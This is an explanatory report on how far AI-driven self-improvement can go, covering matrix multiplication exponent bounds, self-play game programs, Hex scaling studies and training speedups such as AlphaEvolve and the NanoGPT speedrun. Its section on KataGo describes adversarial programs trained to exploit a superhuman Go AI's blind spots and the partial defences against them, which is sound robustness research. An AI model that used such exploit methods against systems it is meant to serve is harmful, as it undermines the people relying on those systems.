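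By 1990 Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd had lowered the upper bound to about 2.3755 using the laser method. It starts with an algebraic operation that takes little computation, repeats it many times, and discards parts of the result until separate matrix products remain. For the next 36 years, all the records came from refinements of this method. *A Refined Laser Method and Faster Matrix Multiplication* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2020) described recent progress as modest, since the bound had gone from 2.37288 to 2.37287 and then, with that paper, to 2.37286. In August 2026 Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues lowered the bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177 in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind coding agent built on a language model, to refine their optimisation program.

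As Alman and colleagues explain, an earlier proof shows that the laser method, in the form used to set these records, cannot get below 2.3078. By August 2026, refinements had closed only about 6% of the gap between 2.3755 and that limit.

### How the exponent fell to 9/4

On 2 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the matrix multiplication exponent ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. Four days later, *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026) reported a bound of 2.37115924, obtained with the older method by optimising over 212,820 variables. OpenAI's proof starts from polynomial multiplication, which is unusually efficient. If two polynomials have p and q coefficients, their product has p + q − 1. A program can evaluate both at p + q − 1 points, multiply the values at each point, and reconstruct the product from the results. This takes p + q − 1 multiplications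 instead of pq.

The rest of the proof converts polynomial products into matrix products. Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, gives a version that needs little more than two inequalities. Call abc the size of the product of an a × b matrix and a b × c matrix. Let v(p, q) be the size of the matrix product that can be obtained from one polynomial product, on average, when a program does very many of them together. Then

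2v(p, q) ≥ v(p, q − 1) + v(p, q + 1)

v(p, 3q + p − 1) ≥ 3v(p, q)

By the first inequality, the gains in v never grow as q increases. By the second, v at least triples while q rises by 2q + p − 1. The next single step must gain at least the average over that stretch, so

v(p, q + 1) ≥ v(p, q) × (1 + 2/(2q + p − 1))

When p and q are equal and large, adding one to q multiplies v by at least about 1 + 2/(3p). Adding one to p as well multiplies v by at least about the same factor again, so v(p, p) grows at least as fast as p^(4/3). An n × n matrix product has size n³ and takes about n^ω multiplications, so a product of size v takes about v^(ω/3). The product of size v(p, p) takes at most 2p − 1 multiplications, so p^(4ω/9) cannot grow faster than p, and ω is at most 9/4.

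For any particular p, the argument gives a weaker bound. Starting from v(1, 1) = 1 and multiplying the guaranteed gains gives these values:

| Coefficients in each polynomial | Upper bound on ω |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.493 |
| 100 | 2.386 |
| 1,000 | 2.344 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.298 |

The polynomials need about 190 coefficients before this calculation improves on Zadeh's bound. To get within 0.001 of 9/4, they need about 10^297.

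Other researchers have rederived the result. OpenAI's proof was for complex numbers, while *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) and *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) extended it to every number system in which division works. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* also proved that no combination of the ingredients it uses can give a bound below 9/4, so the change of method that removed the earlier limit introduced another.

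The exponent for multiplying some long, thin matrices is now known exactly. Amanov and colleagues show that an n × √n matrix can be multiplied by a √n × n matrix in about n² operations, meaning that any exponent above 2 is enough. No exponent below 2 is possible because the product has n² entries.

### Approached but never attained

A method for multiplying m × m matrices with r multiplications can, like Strassen's, be applied recursively to blocks of larger matrices, which gives the exponent log r / log m. In *On the Asymptotic Complexity of Matrix Multiplication* (1982), Coppersmith and Winograd proved that for every such method there is another with a lower exponent. Therefore, no single method of this kind can attain ω, whatever its value. The theorem does not cover algorithms that switch to different methods as the matrices grow.

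This is a true asymptote, which the counting argument rules out for a machine with fixed memory. The two results are compatible because Coppersmith and Winograd put no limit on m. Better methods may need ever larger blocks, which would eventually not fit in a fixed memory.

OpenAI claims that ω is exactly 9/4. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes the 111-page preprint, released on 24 November 2026. The claimed theorem is that any sequence of arithmetic operations that multiplies two n × n matrices includes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, however many additions it uses. The proof is by contradiction. According to the Russian news report *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), a lower exponent would make it possible to check several lists for repeated items with less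 work than a known lower bound allows.

The new lower bound is much less secure than the upper bound. The same report says that OpenAI's machine-checked proof covers only calculations without division, and that nobody had announced an independent review. Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* reports that OpenAI also had to withdraw three mathematical papers in October because of a sign error. The safe lower bound remains 2 until other mathematicians have checked the proof.

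If the proof is right, the search for a lower exponent reached its limit in October, although no one knew it at the time. Individual methods of the kind Coppersmith and Winograd studied would still only approach 9/4. The theorem's bound is weak for small matrices, because n^(9/4)/2 is larger than n² only when n is above 16. For 2 × 2 matrices it gives a lower bound of 3 multiplications, while the true minimum, which Winograd proved in 1971, is 7.

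### Why nobody uses the record algorithms

An exponent describes how an algorithm's work grows with input size, but the amount of work also depends on a constant factor. Yampolskiy notes that the usual notation hides such constants, and that they can determine which of two algorithms is faster in practice. OpenAI's October proof did not construct an algorithm. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives an explicit algorithm for every exponent above 9/4, but calls these algorithms "galactic" because their constants are enormous.

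If an algorithm with exponent 2.25 had a constant a million times that of Strassen's method, it would be faster only for matrices with more than about 58 billion rows. Such a matrix would have over 10^21 entries, too many for any computer to store. Real programs also have to move numbers between memory and processor, and the exponent doesn't account for the time this takes.

More practical research therefore looks for savings on small blocks, even though the exponents are much higher. *Exploiting the Structure in Tensor Decompositions for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers, Moosbauer and Wood, 2026) reduces the exponent of a 6 × 6 method from 2.8075 to 2.8016 while keeping the constant factor reasonable.

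### AI systems and small matrices

AI systems have had some success with small matrices. Strassen's method, applied twice, multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor, which treated the search as a game, found a method that uses 47, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0.

In 2025 AlphaEvolve discovered a way to multiply 4×4 complex matrices using 48 multiplications. It has also made the training of its underlying models more efficient. A language model proposes changes to a program, and, as *Strassen, minus one* describes, an automated checker keeps only the methods that compute the right product. The check can be exact because it only has to multiply out the formulas, so if the search stalls, the checker is unlikely to be the cause.

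DeepMind claimed only that AlphaEvolve had improved on the best known result "in this setting", though news reports often said it had broken a record unbeaten since 1969. Abraham Waksman's 1970 method needs only 46 multiplications, but it relies on xy and yx being equal. This is true of numbers but not of matrices, so the method does not work on blocks.

*A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (June 2025) removed the need for complex numbers in AlphaEvolve's method. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (September 2026) reduced the number of operations besides the 48 multiplications to 204. When this version is applied recursively, its operation count has an exponent of about 2.792 and a constant of 7.375. Winograd's version of Strassen's method has a constant of 6, so the newer method needs fewer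 operations only for matrices with more than about a million rows.

Nobody has proved that 48 multiplications is the minimum for 4 × 4 matrices. The minimum is unknown even for 3 × 3 matrices. The best known method uses 23 multiplications, and Markus Bläser proved in 2003 that at least 19 are necessary. A search that stops at 23 may have reached the minimum, or the minimum may be up to four multiplications lower.

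### Problems with no best program

Sorting and matrix multiplication have a limit, but in 1967 the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that some problems don't. Under his speed-up theorem, for any computable speed-up chosen in advance, such as from t steps to log₂ t, there is a problem for which every program can be sped up by at least that much. If one program solves it in t steps, another takes at most log₂ t steps on all but finitely many inputs. The same applies to the second program and to every program after it, so there is no fastest program.

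The theorem does not establish that self-improvement can continue endlessly in practice. Blum constructed these problems specifically to have the property, and nobody has shown that sorting, training an AI model or any other task of practical interest behaves this way. The theorem also guarantees only that a faster program exists. In a 1971 paper, Blum showed that no general procedure can turn any program for such a problem into one that is significantly faster on all but finitely many inputs.

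Even on the artificial problems, only a few of the improvements could matter. Consider an input on which five successive speed-ups all take effect. The last program takes at least 1 step, and the programs before it, from latest to earliest, take at least 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and 2^65536 steps. The final figure, for the original program, has 19,729 digits. On any input that the original program could finish within the age of the universe, at most four such speed-ups can take effect.

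## Game programs that learn by playing themselves

Chess, Go and checkers involve no chance or hidden information, and their rules can ensure that every game ends. Each position therefore has a definite value, which is the result if neither side makes a mistake (a win for one side or a draw). A computer could in principle find all these values by working backwards from the final positions. A player whose moves never lower the value for its own side plays perfectly, and no improvement could guarantee it a better result.

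A game program can approach this ceiling by playing against itself. On small boards, researchers can measure how far the program remains from the ceiling, and self-taught programs have matched perfect play at the board game Hex. In Go, programs far stronger than any human have lost to opponents that amateurs can beat.

### The self-play loop

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go from the rules alone. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The network starts with random weights, so its first moves are random.

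Before each move, the program searches ahead with 1,600 simulations. A simulation follows moves that the network rates highly and that earlier simulations have rarely tried, until it arrives at a new position, which the network then evaluates. The moves that the search visits most often are usually much stronger than those the network would pick unaided. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and training then adjusts the network to reduce

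(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and v is the network's estimate of it. For each move, π is the share the search gave that move and p is the probability the network gave it. The network learns to predict the winner and to imitate the search. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network something better to imitate.

The loop reaches a fixed point when searching no longer changes the network's choices and the results match its estimates. Perfect play is one fixed point, ignoring the random moves the program adds for variety, but there can be others. If the network misjudges a kind of position that neither side ever steers towards, no game will correct the mistake.

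### Training times and ratings

Researchers usually plot the progress of such programs in Elo points. If players a and b have ratings Eₐ and E_b, the expected score of a, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^((E_b − Eₐ)/400))

A lead of 200 points means an expected score of 76%, and a lead of 400 means 91%. These predictions depend only on the difference between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change them.

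AlphaGo Zero's first run lasted 3 days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it passed AlphaGo Lee, the version that had trained for months and beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues then trained a network twice as deep for 40 days. It reached a rating of 5,185, compared with 4,858 for AlphaGo Master, an earlier program that used human games. With that lead, its expected score against AlphaGo Master was 87%, and it won 89 games out of 100. Without search, its network was rated 3,055.

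*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which used almost the same method for chess, shogi and Go. For each game, the table shows when AlphaZero overtook an established program and how it did in a 100-game match at the end of training. Its opponent in the Go match was the 3-day version of AlphaGo Zero.

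| Game | Time to overtake | Whole run | Final match: wins, draws, losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish, 4 hours | 9 hours | 28, 72, 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo, under 2 hours | 12 hours | 90, 2, 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Lee, 8 hours | 34 hours | 60, 0, 40 |

AlphaZero's chess rating leveled off early in training. The program rose from random play to Stockfish's level in 4 hours. After 5 more hours, it scored 64% in a match against Stockfish, equivalent to a lead of about 100 Elo points. The comparison is rough because the programs had a minute per move in the match but only a second per move in the games used to track AlphaZero's rating during training.

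This flattening does not show that AlphaZero was close to perfect chess. Its network had a fixed size, and the researchers reduced the size of the training adjustments three times during the run. They also noted that frequent draws in chess compress the Elo scale. In a match with 72% draws, a program that never loses leads by only about 100 points.

The choice of horizontal axis can also make a program appear to plateau. Suppose a program gains 500 points for every tenfold increase in training. It gains 500 points between day 1 and day 10 and another 500 between day 10 and day 100, but only 23 of those in the last ten days. On a linear time axis, its progress appears to have almost stopped. A contributor to the forum thread *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks* therefore advises anyone extrapolating a Go program's rating to plot it against the logarithm of the training data.

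Perfect play does not strictly cap a program's rating. If a game is a draw with perfect play, two programs that never lose can still differ in how often they lead weaker opponents into mistakes. A program that already plays perfectly could therefore gain rating points by learning to cause more mistakes.

### Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measures how close programs come to perfect play in Hex. In this game, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. There are no draws, and with perfect play the first player always wins. The program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9, so Jones set its rating to zero and used it as the reference point for how far other programs are from perfect play.

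Jones used the AlphaZero method to train about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The smallest network had one layer with a single neuron, and the largest had 8 layers with 1,024 neurons each. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had the snapshots for each board size play one another, 1,024 games per pair, with each side moving first in half. He then took the best rating any snapshot had achieved for each amount of training compute.

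On every board, this best rating starts at the level of random play, rises in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of compute, and flattens at zero. The slope is about 500 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so a program with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of their games. Jones points out that the odds are the same in a much simpler game, where each player draws random numbers in proportion to their compute and the highest number wins.

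Each step up in board size multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by about 7. The six steps from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 therefore multiply it by about 118,000, while the number of ways to fill the cells grows by a factor of about 2 × 10^34. The networks must therefore have learned patterns that apply to many positions. On the 9 × 9 board, reaching near-perfect play took a little under 3 hours on one graphics card. Results on small boards predicted those on larger ones, and the predictions improved rapidly with each board that Jones added.

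These figures also give a value for the exponent r in the standard growth equation. If strength is defined as 10^(Elo/400), the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds between them, and a gain of 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute means that strength grows as compute^1.25. On hardware of constant speed, compute is proportional to time, so the speed of improvement is proportional to strength^0.2. That makes r about 0.2, far below the 1 required for exponential growth, so strength would grow more slowly than exponentially even if Hex had no ceiling. The estimate applies to the best network for each compute budget, because a network of fixed size levels off earlier.

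*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found similar power laws in Connect Four and Pentago. The programs in such studies mostly play close relatives, which could distort their ratings. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) tested this in Connect Four by leaving out all games between two AlphaZero programs and having the programs play versions of a perfect solver weakened to different degrees. The exponent for network size hardly changed. Jones ran a similar check by rating every program against a single strong one. The slope was 600 points instead of 510, with more noise.

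### Did the Hex programs reach the limit?

The shape of the Hex curve can't show whether the programs reached perfect play or only approached it. Jones fitted connected straight-line segments, which reach zero, representing perfect play, at a finite amount of compute. He also tried smooth S-shaped curves, which approach zero without reaching it, and they fitted about equally well. He chose the straight-line segments because their parameters are easier to interpret.

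Direct matches are better evidence. Jones's best programs came out level with MoHex over 128 games, but the 90% margin of error on a score near one half over that many games is about 7 percentage points, or 50 Elo points. For his training times, Jones counted a rating of −50, an expected score of 43% against MoHex, as almost perfect. A network of fixed size has finitely many possible settings, so by the counting argument it cannot keep getting closer to perfect play forever. The best programs either played perfectly or stalled too close to perfect play for 128 games to show the difference. MoHex also did not target their weaknesses, so they could have mishandled positions that never came up.

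Programs can also improve by searching more during the game. On the 9 × 9 board, 10 times as much training compute could replace about 15 times as much compute during play, until the search covered only a single position. Jones was surprised at first that the two amounts were so close, because he thought search during play needed much less compute than training. His explanation is that a search during play only has to handle the current position, while training has to prepare the network for every position it may meet.

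### Solved games

Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Dozens of computers had worked on the problem almost continuously since 1989. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions and is roughly a million times more complex than Connect Four, which researchers had already solved. According to the University of Alberta (2007), where Schaeffer worked, the team needed to solve only 19 of the openings that begin with three set moves to prove this result.

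A program that follows the proof has strictly reached the limit, because no opponent can beat it from the starting position. Self-play alone could not have established this, because two copies of a program could keep drawing against each other even if they shared a weakness.

The same approach is hopeless for chess at present. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of chess positions at 10^47, about 2 × 10^26 times as many as in checkers. According to Silver and colleagues, chess engines in 2017 typically used tables of perfect moves that covered only positions with up to six or sometimes seven pieces, while a game starts with 32.

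Go on the full 19 × 19 board has about 10^172 positions, and even the 9 × 9 version is unsolved. KataGo's *Extra Networks* explains that the developer of KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, trained a 9 × 9 network partly on positions that the main networks had seriously misjudged. That network generated a large book of openings. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that most of the lines the book rates as draws have remained stable since the 2024 version, while some other evaluations have changed considerably.

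### Are chess engines still improving?

Chess programs are still getting stronger. The Stockfish project, which develops the leading open-source engine, tests each major release against the previous one in game pairs. In each pair, the two versions play the same opening twice, swapping colours after the first game.

| Release | Elo gain over the previous major release | Game pairs won for each one lost |
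|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16 (2023) | up to 50 | up to 12 |
| Stockfish 17 (2024) | up to 46 | up to 4.5 |
| Stockfish 18 (2026) | up to 46 | 4 |
| Stockfish 19 (2026) | up to 44 | more than 3 |

The Elo gains have barely fallen, while the ratio of pairs won to pairs lost has fallen by about three quarters. A reader could easily reach different conclusions about whether progress is slowing, depending on which measure they use.

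Other testers can find almost no gain between the same two versions. A hobbyist list, SCCT (2026), rated Stockfish 18 at 3,803 and Stockfish 17 at 3,800, each give or take 5 points. About 73% of the newer version's games were draws, and the tester suggested that the strong openings he used might explain the small difference. One hobbyist's results are weak evidence about Stockfish, but they illustrate how much a rating gap depends on openings and opponents. The gains the developers reported are the largest they measured.

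Speed can also show progress when draws hide it. The Stockfish project says users who switched from Stockfish 14 to 17 could get about the same quality of analysis at least 6 times faster.

Stockfish's developers keep changing the design of its neural network, and they train it on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a network from Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Its progress therefore does not come from a closed self-play loop, and the developers can lift a limit that would stop one network with one training method. KataGo has also gained from changes to its training. According to its training history, better methods allowed a five-month run that ended in June 2020 to surpass an earlier 19-day run in at most 14 days, and the longer run finished more than 700 points ahead.

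### Superhuman Go programs with a blind spot

KataGo had a serious weakness despite its high rating. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat it. Each attacker played against a copy of KataGo that did not learn, and used KataGo's own network to predict its replies. Training began against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to stronger versions and deeper searches.

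The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of KataGo's compute. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing in such positions and trained a second attacker, which led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and leave it open to capture. This attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman level of search, and 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

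Human amateurs can beat this second attacker. No set of Elo ratings can represent these results. The attacker's 97% score against KataGo implies a rating about 600 points higher than KataGo's. But KataGo is far stronger than the best professionals, who are far stronger than the amateurs who beat the attacker. Elo ratings rely on the assumption that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will usually beat C. This assumption held well enough for Jones's Hex programs but fails badly here.

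A perfect player cannot be exploited by any opponent, so a program's distance from perfect play can also be measured by how much it loses to the opponent that exploits it best. KataGo did almost as badly as possible on this measure, although it played ordinary games brilliantly. The rules of Go always determine the winner, so self-play in Go has a more reliable evaluator than is usually available for self-play among language models. But that evaluator applies only to the games the program actually plays. In theory, idealised forms of self-play converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's training had not done so even after the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single V100 graphics processor.

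### Attempts to repair it

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of training games from positions like those in the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. In one, a version of KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. For the other, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, to see whether KataGo's network design caused the weakness. They trained new attackers against each defended program.

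| Defended program | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo's developer had made the program largely immune to the original attack, and the version from the nine rounds beat all but the last of the attackers it had faced. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of that version's compute, won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Most of the successful new attacks still involved a ring of stones. Humans recognise these attacks as variations on the same trick and defend against them equally well, but the programs had to learn each variation separately.

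A new and quite different attack on the December 2023 version led KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. KataGo played as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions made the recapture illegal. It made this mistake even though its network received information about which moves the rule forbade.

Since a different network design had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. A program that only plays an opponent that matches its strength and chooses moves the same way may stop exploring and settle into a misjudgement both sides share, which this report calls a stall. The stall may not be permanent, because defending against any one fixed attack takes little compute. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them. The researchers suggest developing ways to find a wider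 range of attacks with less compute, or replacing ordinary self-play with methods that train against a varied population of strategies.

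## Training an AI model faster on the same chips

Large AI models train for weeks or months on thousands of chips. An AI system that speeds up its successor's training shortens the self-improvement loop. We can calculate part of the limit on this speedup in advance, because chip makers publish how many operations per second their chips can do, and no training program can exceed that rate. But a better program may train an equally good model with fewer operations, and nobody knows the minimum needed.

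### The roofline

AI models mostly run on graphics processors, or GPUs. Programmers call a routine that runs on a GPU, such as one that multiplies two matrices, a kernel. A kernel must do arithmetic and also move numbers between the chip's memory and its arithmetic units, and either task can hold it up. In 2009 Samuel Williams and colleagues combined these limits in the roofline model:

attainable speed = min(P, I × B)

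P is the chip's peak arithmetic rate and B is its memory bandwidth in bytes per second. I is the kernel's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it does for each byte it moves. On a graph of speed against intensity, the limit slopes upwards to a corner and then turns flat. *KernelSight-LM* (2026) explains that kernels with an intensity below the corner are memory-bound and those above it are compute-bound. The corner is at a different intensity for each type of GPU, so the same kernel can be memory-bound on one and compute-bound on another.

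NVIDIA's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and move 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so a kernel must do about 295 operations per byte moved to use the chip's full arithmetic rate. A kernel that adds two long lists of 16-bit numbers reads two numbers and writes one for each addition. It does one operation per 6 bytes, so it can't exceed 0.56 trillion operations per second, less than 0.1% of the chip's peak. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations but moves only 6n² bytes if the kernel reads and writes each entry once. That is n/3 operations per byte, so matrices with more than about 900 rows can in principle use the full arithmetic rate.

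If a kernel runs at a fraction u of its limit, no rewrite that keeps the same operations and memory traffic can speed it up by more than a factor of 1/u. The best kernels have little left to gain. "FlashAttention-3" (Jay Shah, Tri Dao and colleagues, 2024) reports that well-optimised matrix multiplication reaches 80–90% of the H100's peak. Attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to the words before it, was harder to speed up. The previous version of FlashAttention used only 35% of the peak, and the new one reached 740 trillion operations per second, or 75%. A perfect kernel would be only a third faster than the new version.

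Whole training runs reach a smaller share of the chips' peak speed than single kernels do, because the chips also have to exchange data. NVIDIA claims a world record of 1,648 trillion operations per second per GPU for training the language model DeepSeek-V3 on its newer GB300 system. That is about two thirds of the chip's peak for 16-bit numbers and one third of its peak for 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek-V3 uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word), but those parameters may be on other GPUs, so the GPUs have to send data over the network at every layer. When the chips can no longer complete these transfers while they do arithmetic, adding GPUs stops increasing the speed. The limit is then the network, which the roofline formula leaves out.

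### Scoring AI-written kernels

Several benchmarks from 2026 use the roofline to judge kernels that language models write. *CUDABench* (2026) divides a kernel's speed by its attainable speed. For a kernel that computes mean squared error, the original version scored 0.4% on one GPU and 0.3% on another, while an optimised version scored 78.6% and 74.8%.

These scores exaggerate the improvement. On the first GPU, the optimised kernel did 295.2 billion operations per second, only 2.6 times the original's 115.4 billion. The two versions do different amounts of arithmetic per byte, so the formula gives them different ceilings. Dividing speed by score puts the ceiling at about 376 billion operations per second for the optimised kernel and roughly 29 trillion for the original. A high score therefore means that a kernel uses the chip well for its method, but another method might still be faster.

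*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) instead calculates a limit for each task from a reference program. It contains 235 problems taken from 124 AI models and targets NVIDIA's B200 GPU. According to its developers, NVIDIA's kernel teams also measure their work as a percentage of the hardware limit. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that its automated research system raised the average score from 0.699 to 0.754, where 1 is the estimated limit, closing 18% of the remaining gap.

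An average over many kernels doesn't show how much faster a model will train, because some kernels run far more than others. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) therefore gives more weight to the important ones.

### AlphaEvolve and Amdahl's law

In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into smaller pieces. This made a kernel used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so this is a case of an AI system speeding up the training of its successor. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) cites AlphaEvolve as one of the systems whose discoveries feed back into the infrastructure of AI development.

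Amdahl's law explains why 23% became 1%. If a program spends a fraction f of its time in a routine, and the routine becomes s times faster, the program saves a fraction

f(1 − 1/s)

of its total time. With s = 1.23, the bracket is 0.187, and a total saving of 1% means that f was about 5.3%. However large s becomes, the saving can't exceed f. An infinitely fast version of the kernel would therefore have saved about 5% of Gemini's training time, including the 1% that AlphaEvolve had already saved. DeepMind's figure of 1% is rounded, so the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%.

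AlphaEvolve could halve the training time only by speeding up routines that account for more than half of it. Each speedup also reduces a routine's share of the total, so speeding it up further saves less time. If a routine initially takes 20% of the training time, doubling its speed saves 10% of the original time, doubling it again saves 5%, and a third doubling saves 2.5%.

A faster kernel also doesn't make Gemini any more capable. If a training run takes 100 days, a 1% saving finishes the same model a day earlier. Developers could use that day to train the model further, an option a self-compiling compiler doesn't have, but the extra training would add very little to AlphaEvolve's ability to find the next improvement.

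### The NanoGPT speedrun

In 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a program that reproduced the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, in 45 minutes on eight H100s. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) turned this into a public competition, the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants train a model to a loss of 3.28 on the same chips and text, and the shortest time wins.

The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 3.28 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−3.28), or about 1 in 27. Results vary randomly between runs, so a contestant must submit enough runs to show with 99% confidence that the average loss meets the target.

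The table combines Jordan's list with later figures from *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, METR (2026) and Recursive.

| Date | Time in minutes | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 | Karpathy's program |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 | Muon, a new optimiser |
| 14 October 2024 | 15.2 | Newer network components |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.03 | Faster attention over longer texts |
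| 16 January 2025 | 2.99 | Several changes to attention and the optimiser |
| Autumn 2025 | 2.33 | Many small changes |
| March 2026 | 1.43 | Many small changes |
| June 2026 | 1.29 | Recursive's automated system |

The optimiser is the rule that decides how to change the network's weights after each batch of text. Its proposed change is a matrix, which typically has a large effect in a few directions and a tiny effect in most others. Muon makes these effects roughly equal. It repeatedly applies the polynomial

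p(x) = 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

which acts on the size x of the effect in every direction. An effect of size 0.01 becomes about 0.03, 0.12, 0.40, 1.09 and finally 0.70 after five rounds. Jordan deliberately chose coefficients that never settle at 1, because a polynomial that did would raise small values more slowly. Values between about 0.7 and 1.1 turned out to be good enough. Muon needs only about two thirds as much text to reach a given loss and adds less than 2% to the running time.

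### Passing the hardware floor

The baseline had 124 million parameters and trained on 10 billion tokens. For each token, a parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the network makes its prediction, and about twice as many operations when the training program works out how to adjust the weights. That makes about 6 operations per parameter per token:

6 × 124 million × 10 billion ≈ 7.4 × 10^18 operations

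Eight H100s at peak speed do 7.9 × 10^15 operations per second, so this computation would take them 940 seconds, or about 16 minutes. Karpathy's program ran at about 35% of that speed, so perfect kernels would have made it 2.9 times faster.

The record fell below 16 minutes on 14 October 2024, less than five months after the baseline, and has since fallen by another factor of 12. Contestants cut the time by training on less text. In early 2025, when the record was about 3 minutes, the program needed only 0.73 billion tokens. By the same formula, the arithmetic would take 69 seconds at peak speed, so the chips were running at about 38% of their peak, hardly more than at the start.

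The number of tokens had fallen by a factor of 13.7 and the time by a factor of 15, which leaves a factor of 1.1 for everything else. These figures are rough, because contestants had also changed the network and begun doing some arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the H100 processes twice as fast. But *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, which estimates the number of operations separately for each record, also finds a factor of about 1.1 from 2024 to 2026.

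Better use of the hardware had probably mattered more before 2024. In the same analysis, it accounts for a factor of about 2.25 between 2019 and 2024, after allowing for cheaper chips and fewer operations. However, the analysis uses a rate of 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100, which the chip reaches in 16-bit arithmetic only when half the entries in the matrices are zero. With the usual rate of 989 trillion, the estimate doubles to about 4.5. Either figure could be far off, because the prices and training details behind the estimate are uncertain.

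Sixteen minutes was a hard limit for a model of that size trained on that much text in 16-bit arithmetic. Contestants got below it by changing the method, and each reduction in the number of tokens lowered the limit further. If the program still processed 0.73 billion tokens, the chips would have to run at 89% of their peak to match the current record of 77.5 seconds. No full training run is likely to achieve that, so later contestants have almost certainly reduced the amount of arithmetic further.

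The competition's rules also limit how far the time can fall. In January 2025 one contestant got the time down to 2.77 minutes, well below the official record, by dividing the text into tokens differently. The rules require everyone to use the same tokens, so the run didn't count.

### Where the improvements came from

METR classified the 77 records that 36 contributors had set by March 2026, which together made training 31 times faster. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries account for a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing techniques for 3.0, and new inventions for 1.6. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the later records involved an invention. Much of the early progress therefore came from catching up with published research. The total speedup averages only about 1.6 times per year when spread over the seven years since GPT-2.

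Some of these techniques also work for larger models. Jordan used the October 2024 program to train a network with 1.5 billion parameters, which matched the largest version of GPT-2 on a standard test. This cost $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's program. The cost fell by a factor of about 2.5, less than the speed-up of about 3.5 times on the small network. According to METR, developers have since used Muon to train large models, including Kimi K2.

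METR found four records that a human contestant shared with an AI agent. One agent, Station, discovered that the compiled program was ignoring a setting for how much text attention covers, a bug that people had overlooked for months. METR judged all four contributions fairly shallow, but no more so than a random sample of recent human ones. The record list doesn't show how many attempts failed before each record or how much guidance people gave the agents.

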